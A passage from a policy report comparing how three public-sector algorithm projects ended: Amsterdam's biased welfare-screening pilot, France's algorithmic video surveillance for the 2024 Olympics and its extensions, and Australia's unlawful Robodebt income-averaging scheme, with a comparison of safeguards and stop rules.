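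De Koning and others wanted about twelve more months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, refused, and told the elected city council in late November that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council had learned of the project only in March 2023 and never voted on it, but its members could still question Groot Wassink, and he evidently took that into account.

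The city had built the model in house and estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed screening applicants, although the city's own analysis had found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025, and so far it has no plan to correct them.

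### France's Olympic cameras

France's law for the 2024 Olympics, passed in May 2023, authorised software that analyses live camera footage and alerts staff to eight kinds of event, such as a person entering a forbidden area. It limited the software to large sporting, recreational and cultural events and the transport serving them, banned facial recognition and set an expiry date of 31 March 2025. The French constitution allows experimental provisions only for a limited purpose and time.

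The law also required an evaluation. *Document faisant état de l’avancement des travaux* (Riotton, 2025), a paper for the National Assembly, lists the committee's members. Thirteen sat as independents, including four members of parliament and specialists in data protection and civil liberties. Another ten represented the services involved, including the Paris police and the two transport operators that used the software.

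The Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025) found that performance varied greatly with the type of event. In the table, the figures for RATP, the Paris metro operator, come from the Olympics. The Paris police figures come from the Paralympics because the police recorded no statistics during the Olympics.

| Event | Committee's judgement | Results |
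|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | Broadly satisfactory | RATP: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | Police: 21 alerts, none false |
| Dense crowds | Broadly satisfactory | RATP: 305 correct alerts, 41 false |
| Sudden crowd movements | Uncertain | Police: 2 alerts, none false |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | RATP: 42 correct alerts, 151 false |
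| Firearms | Uneven | Tested only in Cannes; missed some police weapons at first |
| Fires | Very unsatisfactory | Police: 7 alerts, 3 false |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very unsatisfactory | In Cannes, mistook the pavement for a person |

Correct alerts were not always useful. RATP's software produced 2,085 alerts in the three categories shown, and staff considered 14 of them relevant to their operations, or about one in 150. At the national railway, 81 of the 102 abandoned objects that the software correctly identified during the Olympics were cleaning equipment. During the Cannes film festival, the software generated 37,194 alarms, none of which required an officer to intervene. At the Cannes Christmas market, police responded to a weapon alert and found a blunt sword that someone had won at a stall.

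The committee called the software's operational value limited but real. It led to few interventions partly because police already crowded the Olympic sites and often noticed trouble before the cameras detected it. The software helped more near the rowing venue, on a large uninhabited island with no permanent patrols. Results in Cannes also improved between the festival and the Christmas market as staff learned to adjust the settings. These are fair reasons to think the trial understated what the software could do, but they also mean that the Olympics, which were the justification for the experiment, were a poor place to test it.

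Nobody had set a result that would end the experiment. The committee considered the choice between abandoning it, extending it and making it permanent political and outside its remit. Before the report appeared, Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, had told a parliamentary committee that he was very much in favour of renewal. A report for the Sénat, the upper house, concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and found several arguments for an extension.

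Parliament tried to extend the experiment to March 2027 through a law on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, struck out the extension because it had no link to the original bill. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the surveillance itself was constitutional. By then the experiment had already expired under its sunset clause, so it stopped for a time.

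The government tried again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, which would extend the experiment to the end of 2027. Riotton noted that the extension would end more than two years before the games. She supported it because the first trial had not fully measured the technology's potential, but she wanted new tests in the Alps, where the games will take place, and a wider choice of software. Parliament adopted the 2027 date, and the government sought a longer extension before the new period had been evaluated.

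Nuñez had meanwhile become interior minister. In Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*, he defends the software as an indispensable aid to staff who have to watch many screens at once. Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, who co-wrote the Senate's 2025 report, criticised the government for making the system permanent by stealth. Parliament passed the bill, and under the law of 18 August 2026 the experiment runs to the end of 2030.

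The law also widened the experiment. According to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale* (2026), police may now use the software at buildings and other places open to the public that face particular risks, and in the adjoining streets. The Constitutional Council limited each authorisation for permanently threatened sites to three months, but officials can renew it. La Quadrature du Net, a campaign group that opposes the system, warns in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that this could amount to nearly permanent surveillance, and asks whether the evaluation committee will continue. In early October, lawyers were still waiting for the ministerial order listing the sites.

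People under the cameras have had little chance to object. Local officials sometimes published their authorisations late, even after the software had started running. An opposition amendment published by the Assemblée nationale cites a warning from France's Defender of Rights, an independent rights watchdog, that the authorisations were in practice impossible to challenge in urgent court proceedings. The amendment proposed publishing them at least a month in advance. Many of the notices about the software were A4 posters, and the evaluation committee found that passers-by often missed them.

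### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, used simple data matching to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The tax office held each person's annual income, but entitlement to benefits depended on income in each fortnight. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights, which gives the right answer only if the person earned the same amount every fortnight.

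Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of thirteen fortnights. It then issues a debt of A$5,850 that she does not owe.

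Officials had previously asked employers for payslips when the records disagreed. Under the new scheme, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they did not reply, the department could use the average and often added a 10 percent fee.

The Department of Human Services started with manual reviews in 2015, then released the automated version to a limited group in July 2016 and nationally in September, which left two months to learn from the limited release. The department had carried out about 20,000 reviews a year before the change, and at the peak it began about that many each week. The limited release showed that the system could issue letters and calculate debts, but the department did not measure the most important error, the overstatement of debts through averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against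 the federal government, reported in April 2017 that the department had not modelled how many debts this was likely to affect.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. In early 2015 officials told their minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to cabinet indicated that no new legislation would be needed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejects this finding.

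In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not learn from them. The Ombudsman recommended improvements that year but did not rule on whether the scheme was lawful, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation. In 2018 the Department of Social Services received draft advice from a law firm that the practice was unlawful, but never asked for a final version.

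The scheme began to fail when recipients challenged it in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging was not a lawful basis for the debts. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, and days later conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it.

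The government refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after lawyers used evidence from the royal commission to reopen the case. The commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after being pursued for debts under the scheme. By its figures, the scheme had a net cost of about A$565 million, although ministers had expected it to save more than A$1 billion.

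Consequences for individuals have been slower and lighter. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. It named two former heads of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, but could not penalise people who had left the service. Some serving officials were fined, demoted or reprimanded. The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate them. Its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest in that decision, and in February 2025 the anti-corruption commission agreed to investigate all six.

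### The three endings compared

| | Amsterdam | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed beforehand | A measure of bias and a comparison with caseworkers | Expiry date and topics for evaluation, but no pass mark | Expected savings, but no limit on wrongful debts |
| Independent evaluation | City's own analysts; journalists checked the results afterwards | Committee of independents and users, required by law | None before national launch; Ombudsman seven months after it |
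| Power to stop | City official answerable to an elected council | Parliament, with the Constitutional Council reviewing its laws | Ministers, who acted under pressure from court cases |
| Remedy for those harmed | No compensation reported | Court challenges, often too late to matter | Refunds and compensation, mostly years later |

France had the most formal safeguards, including the only sunset clause and the only evaluation required by law, yet its experiment grew. Amsterdam stopped its trial, even though the evaluators worked for the city. This may be because Amsterdam had committed itself to questions that a poor result would answer, while supporters of the cameras in France could treat a poor result as a reason to test them again. No French rule limited how often they could do so.

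Groot Wassink also had other reasons to stop. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, so another biased algorithm would have been politically dangerous. Smart Check was small, and the city did not yet depend on any savings from it. A Dutch city with the same criteria but a large vendor contract might have continued its pilot.

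The Australian case is the best evidence that a remedy is a poor substitute for a stop rule. Recipients eventually obtained refunds through courts independent of the government, but by then the scheme had run for more than four years. A rule requiring the department to check a few hundred averaged debts against payslips before the national launch would have cost little by comparison. It would have worked only if someone outside the department had seen the results, because officials who had disregarded legal advice could also have disregarded a high error rate.

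Three cases cannot show how often pilots end well or which safeguard determines whether they do. These cases are well known because journalists, a statutory committee and a royal commission investigated them, and such investigations usually follow controversy. They also differ too much for a fair comparison, because Amsterdam's software chose people for investigation, France's alerted camera operators, and Australia's calculated debts. They can still disprove general rules. France shows that a sunset clause and an independent evaluation do not guarantee an end to a disappointing pilot, and Amsterdam shows that an official can end one against the wishes of the project team.

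To estimate how common each ending is, researchers would need a list of pilots drawn up at launch, before anyone knew the results. They could record each pilot's criteria, budget and decision-maker, and check a few years later whether it had stopped, continued or grown. Public registers could help if agencies kept the entries for abandoned systems. For example, the Dutch Algorithm Register still has an entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness*, which lists it as out of use with an end date of September 2023.
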